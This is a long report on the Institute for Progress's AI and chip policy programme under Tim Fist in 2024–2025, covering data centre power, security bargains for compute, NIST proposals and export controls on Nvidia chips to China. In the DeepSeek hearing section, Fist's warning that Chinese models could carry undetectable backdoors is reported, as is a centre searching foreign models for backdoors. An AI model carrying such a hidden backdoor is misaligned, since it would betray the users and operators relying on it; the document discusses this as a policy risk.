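# The Institute for Progress's AI and chip policy programme under Tim Fist, 2024–2025

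## The programme's team, aims and channels into government

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on innovation policy, meaning the laws, budgets and agency rules that affect how science and technology advance. Its co-chief executives, Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp, founded it in 2022, according to Wikipedia's *Institute for Progress*. In 2024 Tim Fist, an engineer who had worked on chip policy at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank, came to lead its work on artificial intelligence (AI). Under Fist the programme worked mainly on how to build data centres and their power supply in the United States, which AI chips American companies may sell to China, and what security features those chips should have. All three subjects concern compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training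 and running AI models.

### The institute and its funders

IFP divides its work into metascience (how to fund and organise research), high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. Within these areas, staff choose issues that are important, tractable and neglected, according to IFP's *Team* page. Effective altruists, who try to find where money and effort do the most good, use the same criteria to choose causes. Wikipedia describes IFP as bringing ideas from effective altruism to policymakers.

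The institute lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation among its funders. Most of its funding is not tied to a particular project. It accepts no money from corporations or foreign governments. This matters because the programme advises on what Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, may sell abroad.

Open Philanthropy is IFP's best-documented funder. Its *Institute for Progress* entry records $2,215,000 over 18 months from October 2021, when IFP was still being set up, and three later general support grants totalling $9,341,660 over three years. Good Ventures' *Institute for Progress* record dates $7.8 million of the later sum to March 2023. Open Philanthropy filed these grants under innovation policy, although it has a separate portfolio for risks from advanced AI. It made the first $10 million of them before Fist arrived.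 Other early money came from the Future Fund ($480,000), Sam Bankman-Fried, Emergent Ventures, and Patrick and John Collison, according to EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* entry, which describes IFP's funding as of July 2022. Giving Green's *Institute for Progress* page adds a climate funder, which pays for work on energy permits and transmission lines.

Before Fist, IFP's technology work covered a mix of subjects. Its *Emerging Technology* page lists papers from 2022 on a government testbed for AI, start-ups that serve prisons, SpaceX and crop biotechnology, and one from February 2023 on a new agricultural research agency. IFP returned to AI in October 2023, with testimony to the House Science Committee on where federal AI research money would have the most effect. An April 2024 paper covered the new National Semiconductor Technology Center. None of these titles concerns export controls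 or electricity for data centres.

### Fist and his colleagues

Fist spent four years as a machine learning engineer, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Tim Fist* page. He wrote software for farming, finance and telecommunications, and according to ITIF's *Tim Fist* profile, some of his code runs on a satellite in orbit. He was head of product at Eliiza, a machine learning consultancy, and then head of strategy and governance at Fathom Radiant, which develops AI hardware. By 2023 he was a fellow at CNAS, where he worked on governing AI through computing hardware, according to SEMI's *ASMC 2023 Speaker Bio Tim Fist*.

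CNAS (2024) announced on 22 March 2024 that Fist, after about a year as a full-time fellow, was becoming an adjunct. He joined IFP as a senior technology fellow, probably that spring, since the earliest item on IFP's *Tim Fist* page, the introduction to a series on data centres, is dated 10 June 2024. He was promoted between December 2024, when a newspaper byline still listed him as a senior fellow, and 8 April 2025, when he appeared before Congress as director of emerging technology policy. He kept his CNAS affiliation throughout and was also a doctoral candidate in engineering at Oxford, studying AI chip security.

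The colleagues most closely tied to the chip work arrived later. Tao Burga had been a fellow on compute policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and the first publication on IFP's *Tao Burga* page dates from March 2025. Georgia Adamson came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, and the first publication on IFP's *Georgia Adamson* page is a report from October 2025. Saif Khan probably joined between the two, since an undated IFP staff list includes him and Burga but not Adamson. Khan had government experience that the others lacked. According to IFP's *Saif Khan* page, he had been counselor to the Secretary of Commerce and the Secretary's principal adviser on AI, had handled semiconductor policy at the National Security Council, and had advised the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

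Arnab Datta, who worked with Fist on data centres and power, was on a different team, as IFP's director of infrastructure policy. So in 2024 the programme consisted largely of Fist and whatever help he could get from the rest of the institute.

### Two agencies in the Commerce Department

Khan's old department contains the two agencies on which most of the programme's proposals depend. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls on dual-use goods, meaning products with both civilian and military uses. These include advanced AI chips, so BIS decides which chips need a licence for which country. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement science and the voluntary standards based on it, but does not regulate. IFP's *The Case for a NIST Foundation* (June 2024) recounts that NIST developed MNIST, a database on which researchers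 have tested image recognition since the 1990s, and a Risk Management Framework for organisations that build or use AI. NIST also housed the AI Safety Institute, a small federal team that evaluated advanced models. The two agencies' work overlaps in export rules for chips, which need technical thresholds set by people in government who understand chips and models well enough.

Both agencies were short of money. AIP's *Effort to Create Fundraising Arm for NIST Advances in House* (2024) reported that Congress had cut NIST's base budget by 8% to $1.16 billion for fiscal 2024. IFP described leaking ceilings at NIST that damaged scientific equipment. BIS had even less money relative to its task. IFP noted that a single shipment of AI chips in one smuggling case was worth almost twice the agency's budget for enforcing export controls.

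### Path dependence and the AI Action Plan

The programme's aims rest on the idea that technology can be path-dependent, meaning that early choices narrow later ones because users, suppliers and standards gather around whatever came first. If AI develops this way, the order in which its parts arrive matters as well as the speed, and a government can do some good by helping the protective and publicly useful parts arrive earlier. The *Timothy Fist* page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, uses the usual name for this idea, "differential technological development", to describe his work.

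IFP gave its fullest statement of the programme's aims in March 2025, after the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what an AI Action Plan should contain. Its response made 12 recommendations (IFP, 2025). It argued that companies were spending enormous sums on AI, but mostly to make models more capable and find commercial uses for them. Work on robustness, verification, security and interpretability (understanding why a model produces the output it does) had not kept pace. IFP argued that federal funding could steer AI research as it had steered the early internet, solar power and genomics.

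IFP argued that competition leads AI developers to underinvest in security, because a developer that spends enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind rivals that spend less. It proposed that government offer developers speed or money in exchange for security.

| Area | Recommendations | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and energy | Special Compute Zones, with fast permits and power in return for strong security | White House, Department of Energy |
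| Open-source models | Prize competitions; free or subsidised hosting on the National AI Research Resource | Federal research agencies |
| Research | A grand challenge for interpretability; hardware security; formally verified software; a highly secure pilot data centre | Defense Department, National Science Foundation, NIST |
| Model evaluation | A national security mission for the AI Safety Institute | Commerce Secretary or National Security Council |
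| Talent | Faster and wider visa routes for AI researchers and founders | Immigration agencies |
| Export controls | Looser limits for chips with security features; controls on chips suited to inference (running a trained model); more money for BIS | BIS, Congress |

The agenda is clearest in the research proposals. Formally verified software comes with a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. It is very hard to hack but very slow to make. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took five years. IFP expected AI to help attackers find flaws, and wanted a federal programme to make AI just as useful for writing such proofs. The pilot data centre was to reach "Security Level 4" on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which means a site can withstand routine attacks by the most capable states. No AI training centre met that standard at the time.

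IFP backed BIS's request for another $32 million, about a quarter of the price of one F-35 fighter. It also suggested ways to raise the agency's capacity without a larger appropriation: charging fees for some licence applications, rewarding whistleblowers from the fines on violators, and letting private citizens sue violators and keep part of the penalty.

IFP qualified the submission's premise of path dependence for open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. Governments and large firms take so long to buy software that their first choice of model may stick. Most users, however, can switch models very easily, so IFP doubted that Washington could lock in American models as the world standard. It proposed making them more reliable instead. Path dependence seems to describe power plants, chip supply and slow institutional buyers better than AI models themselves, and much of the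 programme's later work concerned chips and power.

In April 2025 IFP also published an analysis of others' recommendations to the White House for the Action Plan. The larger follow-up was *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals dated 11 August 2025. IFP's *Emerging Technology* page lists fifteen essays besides the introduction, each on one project. About half propose ways to speed up useful science, such as a database of a million peptides for training models that design antibiotics, or automated laboratories for testing new materials. Most of the others propose protective measures. "The Great Refactor" would use AI to rewrite vulnerable open-source code at scale, another essay proposes wide genetic monitoring for new pathogens, and a third raises the March target for data centres from Security Level 4 to 5. In January 2026 IFP turned the collection into a standing call for proposals.

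### The DeepSeek hearing

IFP reaches government through its publications, technical help to agencies and briefings on Capitol Hill. Its most visible appearance in Congress was at a hearing on DeepSeek held by the House Science Committee's research and technology subcommittee on 8 April 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released two strong open models, V3 and R1, that winter, which some commentators called a "Sputnik moment". IFP testified alongside Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Gregory Allen of CSIS and Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *DeepSeek* (2025) page.

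Fist (2025) rejected the comparison of DeepSeek with Sputnik. DeepSeek's models matched American ones from about eight months earlier, and the company had trained them on Nvidia chips with methods that built on American research. The computing costs for V3 were a reported $5.6 million, roughly a tenth of what a comparable American model had cost. Fist pointed out that reaching a given level of performance becomes about four times cheaper each year. At that rate, costs fall by a factor of about two and a half in eight months, which leaves a further factor of four to be explained by DeepSeek's engineering or by differences in how the two figures were calculated.

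He drew three lessons. The first was that cheap Chinese models could carry hidden backdoors that nobody can reliably detect, which would be a modest danger in a chatbot but a serious one in an agent that maintains software or does research on its own. The second was that DeepSeek's work had caught Washington unprepared even though the company had published it openly. The third was that DeepSeek's dependence on American chips gave the United States leverage, so export controls should stay despite their gaps. Thierer disagreed with the third. In testimony quoted in R Street Institute's *Congress investigates threats from China's DeepSeek to U.S. national security*, he said the United States would not "bottle up all Chinese AI advances" with "analog era" trade restrictions.

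Most of Fist's requests came from the March submission, adapted to the committee he was addressing. The secure pilot data centre, a Defense Department project in March, became a Department of Energy project. He replaced the visa proposals with a database of promising foreign researchers, which he explicitly presented as separate from immigration reform. He also proposed an idea that was not in the submission, "pre-deployment hardening". A developer that found a new hacking ability in its model would warn the government and the operators of critical infrastructure, then use the same model to find and patch the weaknesses. Fist argued that testing a model before release does little good if somebody else will soon publish an equally capable one for free. TechTarget reported that his first priority was security, above all for AI agents.

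### A technical team inside NIST

Fist proposed a permanent team of experts to help the US government anticipate advances in AI and chips. The team would predict what unreleased models could do, read the specifications of foreign chips, combine intelligence reports with information from American developers, and forecast the consequences, particularly for cyber and biological threats. It would also advise on the technical parameters in export controls. Fist cited Huawei and DeepSeek as examples of the need for such a team. In 2023 Huawei, a Chinese company, had surprised US officials with a phone whose chip was more advanced than they thought China could make.

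IFP wanted the team at the AI Safety Institute because NIST could hire flexibly, paid well by government standards and was trusted by industry. Recruitment would still be hard because few people outside the leading companies had worked on the largest models, and those who had were often in their twenties, while the median federal scientist or engineer was over 45. IFP also warned that without a clear demand from the White House, the institute would fall back on NIST's habit of writing voluntary guidelines.

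In June 2025 NIST (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026). The duties listed on NIST's CAISSI page overlap considerably with IFP's design: the centre assesses American and adversary systems, looks for backdoors in foreign models and works with the intelligence agencies. The list doesn't include forecasting unreleased models, analysing foreign chips or advising on export thresholds. The centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released openly in June 2026, also falls short of the early warning Fist had in mind.

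In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A month earlier IFP had published an estimate of the resources the centre would need.

### A foundation for NIST

The programme's first proposal for NIST, in June 2024, had been a way to bring in private money. Congress has set up non-profit foundations beside several research agencies to raise donations and spend them on things the agency cannot easily do itself. By IFP's count they bring in $67 on average for every federal dollar they receive. A NIST foundation, it suggested, could do four things:

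- pay for engineers from small firms to take part in international standard-setting, which costs a company about $300,000 a year for one full-time participant;
- fund fellowships at salaries closer to those in industry;
- start partnerships with companies quickly when a new technology appears;
- run prize competitions and industry consortia.

Donors might buy influence over the agency that measures their products. IFP acknowledged this risk and asked Congress for safeguards against conflicts of interest.

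The House Science Committee had passed the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act on a voice vote on 13 June 2024, five days before IFP's paper appeared, so the paper supported an existing proposal. The bill provided for an unpaid board of eleven. Four former NIST directors endorsed it, and the Office of Senator Coons' *EPIC Act One Pager* also lists IFP as an endorser. In December 2024, Fist and Walter Copan, one of those former directors, made the case to a defence readership in *To counter China and support national security, Congress must empower NIST* (Copan and Fist, 2024). House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 8673, the EPIC Act* (2024) page lists the committee vote as the last action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

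Representatives Haley Stevens and Obernolte reintroduced the bill on 1 April 2025, according to the text of the House of Representatives' *H.R. 2582* (2025), and senators introduced a companion bill. Obernolte chaired the subcommittee that heard Fist a week later, and Stevens was its senior Democrat. Fist recommended the foundation to them as a home for prizes in open-source AI. In May 2026, congress.wiki's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* page still listed no action on the bill after its referral to committee.

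### Staff with government experience

Hiring gave the programme a more direct link to the agencies it advised. Before joining IFP, Khan had coordinated AI policy for the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS and NIST. IFP sent recommendations to all three. Adamson later moved into government, and by late 2026 she was a senior policy adviser at NIST's AI centre, while IFP still listed her as a fellow.

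## Building AI data centres and their power supply in the United States

Fist's first large project at IFP was a series about where companies would build the next AI data centres and how they would power them. *Compute in America* (2024) introduced the series and set out three goals: to build the infrastructure in the United States, to power it with new energy technologies, and to develop better ways to protect the AI models inside. Brian Potter wrote the first part, on how a data centre works. Fist and Datta forecast demand in October 2024 and published a plan for government in February 2025.

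### How much power AI needs

A data centre is a building full of computers, with equipment that brings in electricity and removes heat. Potter explains in the Institute for Progress's *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024) that operators usually measure its size in watts rather than floor area. A large one draws 100 megawatts (MW), about as much as 75,000 homes. A typical rack (a cabinet of computers) uses 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips uses 120. Air can cool racks that use up to about 20 to 30 kilowatts, or perhaps 50 with extra equipment, so data centres for AI increasingly need liquid cooling. Companies can put up the building in one or two years, but getting power to it often takes three years or more.

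The computation used to train the most demanding models had been growing about fivefold a year. Fist and Datta doubted that developers could sustain this growth without larger clusters, which are groups of linked computers that work on the same task. Developers could use their chips more fully, but even perfect use would cut the hardware they need by a factor of only 2.5. They could also train for longer, but this would cut it by a factor of at most 4.4, because beyond about 14 months they would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. Together the two savings give a factor of 11, equal to about 18 months of growth. Fist and Datta therefore expected the largest clusters to need about a million chips and 5 gigawatts of power by 2030. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly needed 25,000 chips and 0.03 gigawatts.

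Fist and Datta forecast that AI's worldwide demand for power would grow by about 130 GW by 2030, from around 10 GW. They started from the 4.8 million AI chips made in 2023, assumed that output would grow by 50% a year and that owners would retire a quarter of their chips each year, and multiplied the result by the power each chip needs. This was the highest of five estimates. Allowing for more efficient buildings reduced it to 105 GW, and a Goldman Sachs forecast was only 20 GW. Their published working mistakenly puts output in 2030 at 40 million chips a year; growth of 50% a year from 4.8 million would give about 82 million.

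They compared the 130 GW with a forecast that American power generation would grow by only 30 GW, and concluded that companies would have to build most new AI capacity abroad. One developer had already proposed a campus of almost 5 GW in Brazil, and Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. But comparing world demand with American supply shows a shortage only if the United States intends to host most of the world's AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it already had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025. Few other countries have enough electricity to replace the United States as host. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 GW would take up about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

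### Why owners care more about speed than price

The plan, which the Institute for Progress published as the third part of the series, explains what kind of power AI companies want with an example based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Buying one chip and building its share of a data centre cost about $45,000. Spread over a working life of four years, that is $11,250 a year. The chip draws 700 watts at its peak. IFP assumed that it runs at 80% of its peak power on average and that cooling and other overheads add a quarter:

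700 W × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours × $0.09 per kilowatt-hour ≈ $552 a year

Electricity costs about 5% as much as the hardware. Doubling its price would raise the owner's total yearly cost per chip by less than 5%, from $11,802 to $12,354. If the chip sat idle for a month for lack of power, the owner would lose about $940, more than the cost of a year and a half of electricity. So it makes sense to pay extra for power that arrives early and is firm, meaning available day and night. Solar and wind can supply firm power only with enough batteries.

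### What holds up new power plants

AI data centres can draw power from the grid, but new connections are slow. The United States added about 4,000 miles of transmission lines in 2013 and closer to 500 a year a decade later. A new line takes ten years on average, because every jurisdiction on the route has to approve it and the builder needs rights over every private plot it crosses. One line from Kansas to Indiana needs the consent of 1,700 landowners. Almost 12,000 energy projects were waiting for a grid connection in 2024, and developers typically withdraw more than 70% of such projects. Fist and Datta concluded that AI companies would do better to generate power on site ("behind the meter").

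Gas is the quickest way to do this, since an efficient plant can take as little as three years to build, but turbines are hard to get. IFP reported that GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, had sold out beyond 2030. Its evidence was a social media post and interviews with two industry experts who described similar shortages, so the date is uncertain. Gas is also a financial risk because a plant may need close to 20 years to pay for itself, while the chips it powers last about four. The chips' owner can move to a site with cheaper power each time it replaces them.

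Nuclear plants take longer. The latest American one, Vogtle in Georgia, was seven years late and $17 billion over budget. Small modular reactors, which manufacturers would make in factories and assemble on site, should be faster to build, but by 2024 only Russia and China were operating any, and those had taken 11 and 9 years.

The first American attempt failed because of cost. A group of utilities in Utah had agreed to buy 26% of the output at $59 per megawatt-hour from NuScale, the company that designed the reactor. When materials and borrowing became more expensive, NuScale asked for a new agreement covering 80% of the output at $89. The utilities refused, and the project ended. (IFP's report gives these prices per kilowatt-hour, which would make them a thousand times higher.) The rejected price, 8.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, is almost exactly what IFP assumed an H100's owner pays for electricity,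 so an AI company could easily have afforded it.

AI companies mostly support new power plants through purchase agreements, promising to pay for electricity once it is delivered. The developer still has to raise the money to build and bear the risk of delays and cost overruns. Banks prefer technologies with a long record, and investors who want clean energy tax credits can get them from a solar farm with much less risk. IFP called this problem the "cost of uncertainty". It wanted technology companies to invest at the start, as Amazon had with $500 million for the reactor company X-energy, and the government to share more of the remaining risk.

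IFP was most hopeful about enhanced geothermal power. Drillers fracture hot rock underground, send cold water down one well and bring hot water up through two others to generate electricity. If each set of three wells produces 10 MW, a 5 GW cluster needs 500 sets, or 1,500 wells. IFP calculated that the number of wells drilled in five American shale regions over the previous five years would have been enough for more than 130 GW. That implies about 39,000 wells, so the cluster would need about 4% as many. The oil and gas industry could probably drill them, but it is less clear that the wells would produce the power. Fervo's pilot plant in Nevada, which supplies Google, was producing 3.5 MW. The calculation also assumes that the heat is there and that somebody will finance the wells.

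### The Special Compute Zone bargain

IFP proposed that the government designate "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build training clusters of at least 5 GW. Companies usually run finished models near their users but can train new ones wherever there is enough power. The zones could therefore go on federal land, beside nuclear plants, in areas with good geothermal resources, or at the 74 coal plants that were about to close, which had a combined capacity of 35 GW. In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the proposal, Fist adds that working in a few places means fewer parties have to agree.

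A White House "czar" would coordinate the programme. The government would provide land and loans, and speed up or waive environmental reviews. It would also use Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president order suppliers to fill national defence contracts before others. Data centres would then get turbines, transformers and switchgear first. This would help the zones but would not by itself produce more turbines, so while manufacturers are sold out, other buyers, perhaps utilities, would have to wait longer.

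IFP wanted to offer fast access to power only to companies that agreed to protect their models against state-backed hackers. It calls weak security a market failure because the company pays the whole cost of preventing a theft, while much of the harm from one falls on the public. Training a model is very expensive, but a thief can run a stolen copy fairly cheaply. Competition between developers makes the problem worse. Fast access to power is valuable enough to make up for the cost of protection. Congress had set a precedent with the CHIPS and Science Act, which attached security conditions to subsidies for chip factories.

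IFP listed existing security standards that companies could start with, including the Defense Department's strictest certification for contractors and the "High" baseline for cloud services that hold sensitive government data. It admitted that these were not enough, and wanted intelligence agencies to help design the sites, vet staff, track equipment shipments and test the data centres' security by attacking them.

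Fist and Datta used RAND's security scale to set a target. Level 1 stops an amateur with $1,000, and Level 5 might stop a leading state that spends $1 billion on one operation. They aimed for Level 4, which they considered ambitious but attainable. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's *Launch Sequence* essay, raised the target and called for a national effort to reach Level 5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, even the best current practice at AI companies falls short of Level 5, and on their present path the companies will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research.

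The bargain works only if companies need what the government offers, and many may not. Epoch AI notes that companies plan their largest sites in states such as Texas, which have plenty of gas and fewer regulations. A company that builds there on private land with private money has little reason to accept federal security requirements.

### Could the Defense Production Act override environmental review?

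The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before approving them. The requirement covers projects on federal land and many that receive federal money. A full study took 4.6 years on average in 2012. Agencies can skip it for categorical exclusions, which are types of action that normally do little harm. The Energy Department typically processes these in a day or two. IFP wanted new exclusions for early work such as design and buying materials. Federal loans could then pay for this work, which developers otherwise have to fund themselves until the review is over.

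IFP also suggested using Title III of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president lend money to expand industries that matter for defence, "without regard to the limitations of existing law". It argued that this clause probably lets agencies skip NEPA for important data centres, and perhaps override state and local rules such as zoning. It noted that courts have read similar clauses in other laws broadly.

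This is the least certain part of the plan. IFP acknowledges that it would break with practice, because every project under the Act has so far gone through NEPA review and federal regulations require it. The clause is in the section on lending, so a court might accept that it removes limits on loans but not that it exempts the projects they fund from environmental law. Overriding a state's zoning rules would be even harder to defend. IFP also notes that the first Trump administration lost many lawsuits because it repealed rules too hastily.

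Even if the argument is right, it may not help much with financing. The plan is meant to reduce uncertainty for investors, but until a court rules on the clause, a lender has to allow for the chance that a judge will stop construction halfway. Categorical exclusions are slower to set up but much safer to rely on.

### Biden's order

President Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure on 14 January 2025, a few weeks before IFP published its plan. As the text in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) sets out, the Defense and Energy Departments were each to find at least three sites for advanced AI data centres and lease them to companies, which would aim to have them running by the end of 2027. IFP supported the approach but objected that the order:

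- had no comprehensive plan for faster permits and did nothing about the shortage of turbines;
- required clean energy, although gas would have to supply much of the power at first;
- set security requirements that were too weak to stop America's adversaries.

The objection about permits is partly fair, because the order sped up environmental reviews but did not remove them. It directed agencies to aim to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025, to assign staff to the reviews and to study the common effects of data centres once for all the sites. It counted gas plants as clean if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. No American plant of the efficient type that data centre developers want had yet captured that much at full scale, so in practice the rule excluded gas for the first few years.

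IFP's complaint about security is harder to judge because the order left most of the details to be decided later. Companies would have to follow standards chosen by NIST and its AI Safety Institute, and agree to let the institute study their models. The Defense Department had a year to write stricter rules for hardware on its sites, using the same "High" cloud standards IFP recommended. The order fell short of Level 4, but it made security a condition of using federal land, which was the central idea of IFP's bargain.

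### Trump's order and the AI Action Plan

IFP asked President Trump for a new order fixing these problems, and included the zones in its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan. The administration published the plan in July. On 23 July Trump also signed a permitting order that revoked Biden's order, according to the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The table compares IFP's proposals with Trump's order and with the infrastructure chapter of the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

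| IFP's proposal | Action Plan, infrastructure chapter | Permitting order |
|---|---|---|
| A czar to coordinate the work | No | No; several departments share it |
| Federal land for data centres | Yes | Yes, including military bases |
| Reuse of old energy and industrial sites | Keeps existing power plants open | Yes, on polluted or abandoned sites |
| New categorical exclusions | Yes | Yes |
| Loans and other finance | No | Yes, led by the Commerce Department |
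| Priority orders for turbines and transformers | No | No |
| Environmental waivers under the Defense Production Act | No | No |
| Gas as an early source of power | Favours power available on demand | Yes, with coal, nuclear and geothermal |
| Security conditions for AI companies | No | No |

The order fully meets IFP's objection about clean energy and meets much of its objection about permits. To free loans from environmental review, it presumes that NEPA does not apply when federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, a more modest approach than the "without regard" clause. The order is also much broader than IFP's plan because it covers data centres as small as just over 100 MW, a fiftieth of the size IFP had in mind.

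Federal policy differs most from IFP's proposals on security. The White House plan calls for new technical standards for highly secure data centres, but only for military and intelligence use. It also bars equipment from foreign adversaries and tells agencies to help AI companies guard against hackers and disloyal staff. None of this is a condition of getting land, money or faster permits. Since the order also cancelled Biden's security terms, companies now get more federal help than they did in January 2025 and must do less in return, which is close to the opposite of what IFP proposed.

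Neither the order nor the infrastructure chapter mentions IFP. The similarities are weak evidence of its influence, because many of the ideas were already common. Biden's order had offered federal land and told agencies to apply existing exclusions. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), published the same month, also covered federal land, permits and transmission.

### Objections to the building programme

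The largest AI data centre projects are now on the scale of a gigawatt. That is about ten times the size of the biggest clusters when IFP published its plan, and a fifth of the plan's 5 GW target. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

Sceptics doubted that AI would need so much power. More efficient equipment had kept American data centres' electricity use about the same in 2017 as in 2007, even though internet traffic grew more than twentyfold. Potter replied that most of those savings came from cooling and other overheads, which now account for only about a tenth of the electricity at the best sites. He expected demand to fall between the extremes. Spending since then supports forecasts of rapid growth, though it reflects what companies expect to earn rather than what customers will pay. The Climate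 and Community Institute, a left-wing think tank, still describes the urgency of the AI race as industry-led hype, and objects that the public is subsidising some of the richest companies in the world.

If demand does fall short, households could end up paying for power lines and plants that nobody needs. An Ohio utility proposed to prevent this by charging data centres for at least 90% of the power they request, whether or not they use it. Generating power on site avoids some of the cost of new lines, but a data centre that buys the output of an existing plant takes that power away from everyone else. Opponents of Amazon's deal with a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made this argument in a legal challenge. Biden's order made companies on federal sites pay for the power plants and lines they needed, but Trump's order has no such rule.

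IFP argued that gas would fill the gap until geothermal and nuclear power were ready, and that companies could make up for the emissions by adding clean power to the grid later. Google's emissions had already risen by 48% since 2019, largely because of data centres. IFP thought cheaper clean power might make many gas plants uneconomic by the early 2030s, but its own analysis also gives a reason to expect them to last longer. Once a company has paid for a gas plant, for many years it can cost less to run that plant than to build something cleaner.

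## Export controls on AI chips sold to China

China can generate several times as much electricity as the United States, so its AI companies worry less about power than about chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. The US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. In 2025 IFP published three reports, each about a chip that Nvidia wanted to sell to China: the H20 in April, the B30A in October and the H200 in December. IFP opposed all three sales. The government blocked sales of the H20 but later allowed them, refused to allow sales of the B30A, and approved sales of the H200 a day after IFP's report came out.

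### How Nvidia designed the H20

The 2022 rule applied to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on its H100 and sold the result in China as the H800. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles, and performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area. Most chips need a licence once their TPP reaches 2,400, but those with a high performance density need one at 1,600.

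The H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,368, just under the limit. Neither rule covered memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the H100 has. Bandwidth matters little for training but a great deal for inference, so the H20 was much slower than the banned H100 at training and about 20% faster at inference.

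IFP argued that BIS had written its limits when inference contributed little to developing advanced models. By 2025 developers were using inference to generate training data, to train models by trial and error, and to let finished models reason for longer. IFP suggested that BIS either add a limit on memory bandwidth or restrict any data centre chip packaged with the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that BIS already controlled when it was sold separately.

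### Would the H20 orders have broken the supercomputer rule?

IFP also argued that BIS could stop the H20 without a new rule. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth. An end-use control already prohibited the export of such chips for a "supercomputer" in China, which BIS defines as a system that can perform at least 200 petaflops in single precision (200,000 trillion calculations a second on 32-bit numbers) within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP's calculation has three steps:

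- $16 billion ÷ $12,000 per chip ≈ 1.33 million chips
- 200,000 teraflops ÷ 74 teraflops per chip ≈ 2,703 chips to reach the limit
- 1.33 million ÷ 2,703 ≈ 494 clusters

To comply with the law, the three companies would have had to split their chips among at least 494 clusters. Companies rarely do this, because large clusters are more efficient. IFP estimated that 2,703 H20s and the aisles between them would fill about 15,300 cubic feet, well within the volume in the definition.

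The 74 teraflops figure is for TF32, an Nvidia format that takes up 32 bits but calculates with only 19 of them. The H20's speed in ordinary single precision (FP32) is 44 teraflops. At that speed, a cluster reaches the limit at about 4,500 chips, and the buyers would need about 290 clusters. The larger cluster would still fit within the specified volume, at roughly 26,000 cubic feet. The argument based on the size of the order therefore still holds under the stricter figure.

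It is less certain that every large building full of H20s is one "system". BIS's definition describes a typical supercomputer as thousands of closely coupled processing cores, but a company that uses H20s for inference can run many copies of a model on small groups of chips, with little need to connect the groups. IFP could reply that a single large training cluster would be enough for a violation, and that an exporter is responsible if it knows a violation is highly probable.

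IFP's second piece of evidence was Hunyuan-Large, a model that Tencent trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. IFP calculated that this would have taken four to nine months on fewer than 2,703 H20s. DeepSeek had trained V3, a model of similar size, much faster, so Tencent probably had a bigger cluster. IFP gives V3's training time as four months in its main text and under two months in its appendix. DeepSeek's technical report supports the appendix, listing 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days.

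This evidence is weak, though IFP's summary calls a breach by Tencent "very likely". Tencent did not disclose how long its training took, and there is no particular reason to assume that it matched DeepSeek's speed. Its published code mentions H20s, but the instructions cover only fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, so Tencent may have done the main training on other chips. The 44-teraflop figure also weakens IFP's case much more here. A legal cluster of 4,500 chips could have trained the model in 67 to 151 days, and one of IFP's notes gives that same range, apparently left over from an earlier version of the calculation.

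IFP thought DeepSeek had probably broken the rule as well. Whether it had depends almost entirely on the number format used to measure the chips' performance. An H800 delivers about 67 teraflops in ordinary single precision, so DeepSeek's 2,048 chips reach 137 petaflops, which is within the limit. The same chips reach about 1,000 petaflops in TF32, which is over it.

### The government's notice to Nvidia

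In a report published on 15 April 2025, IFP asked BIS to send Nvidia an is-informed letter, a notice that tells one company that an export now needs a licence. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing the same day that the government had told it on 9 April that the H20 needed a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). The published report therefore cannot have caused the decision.

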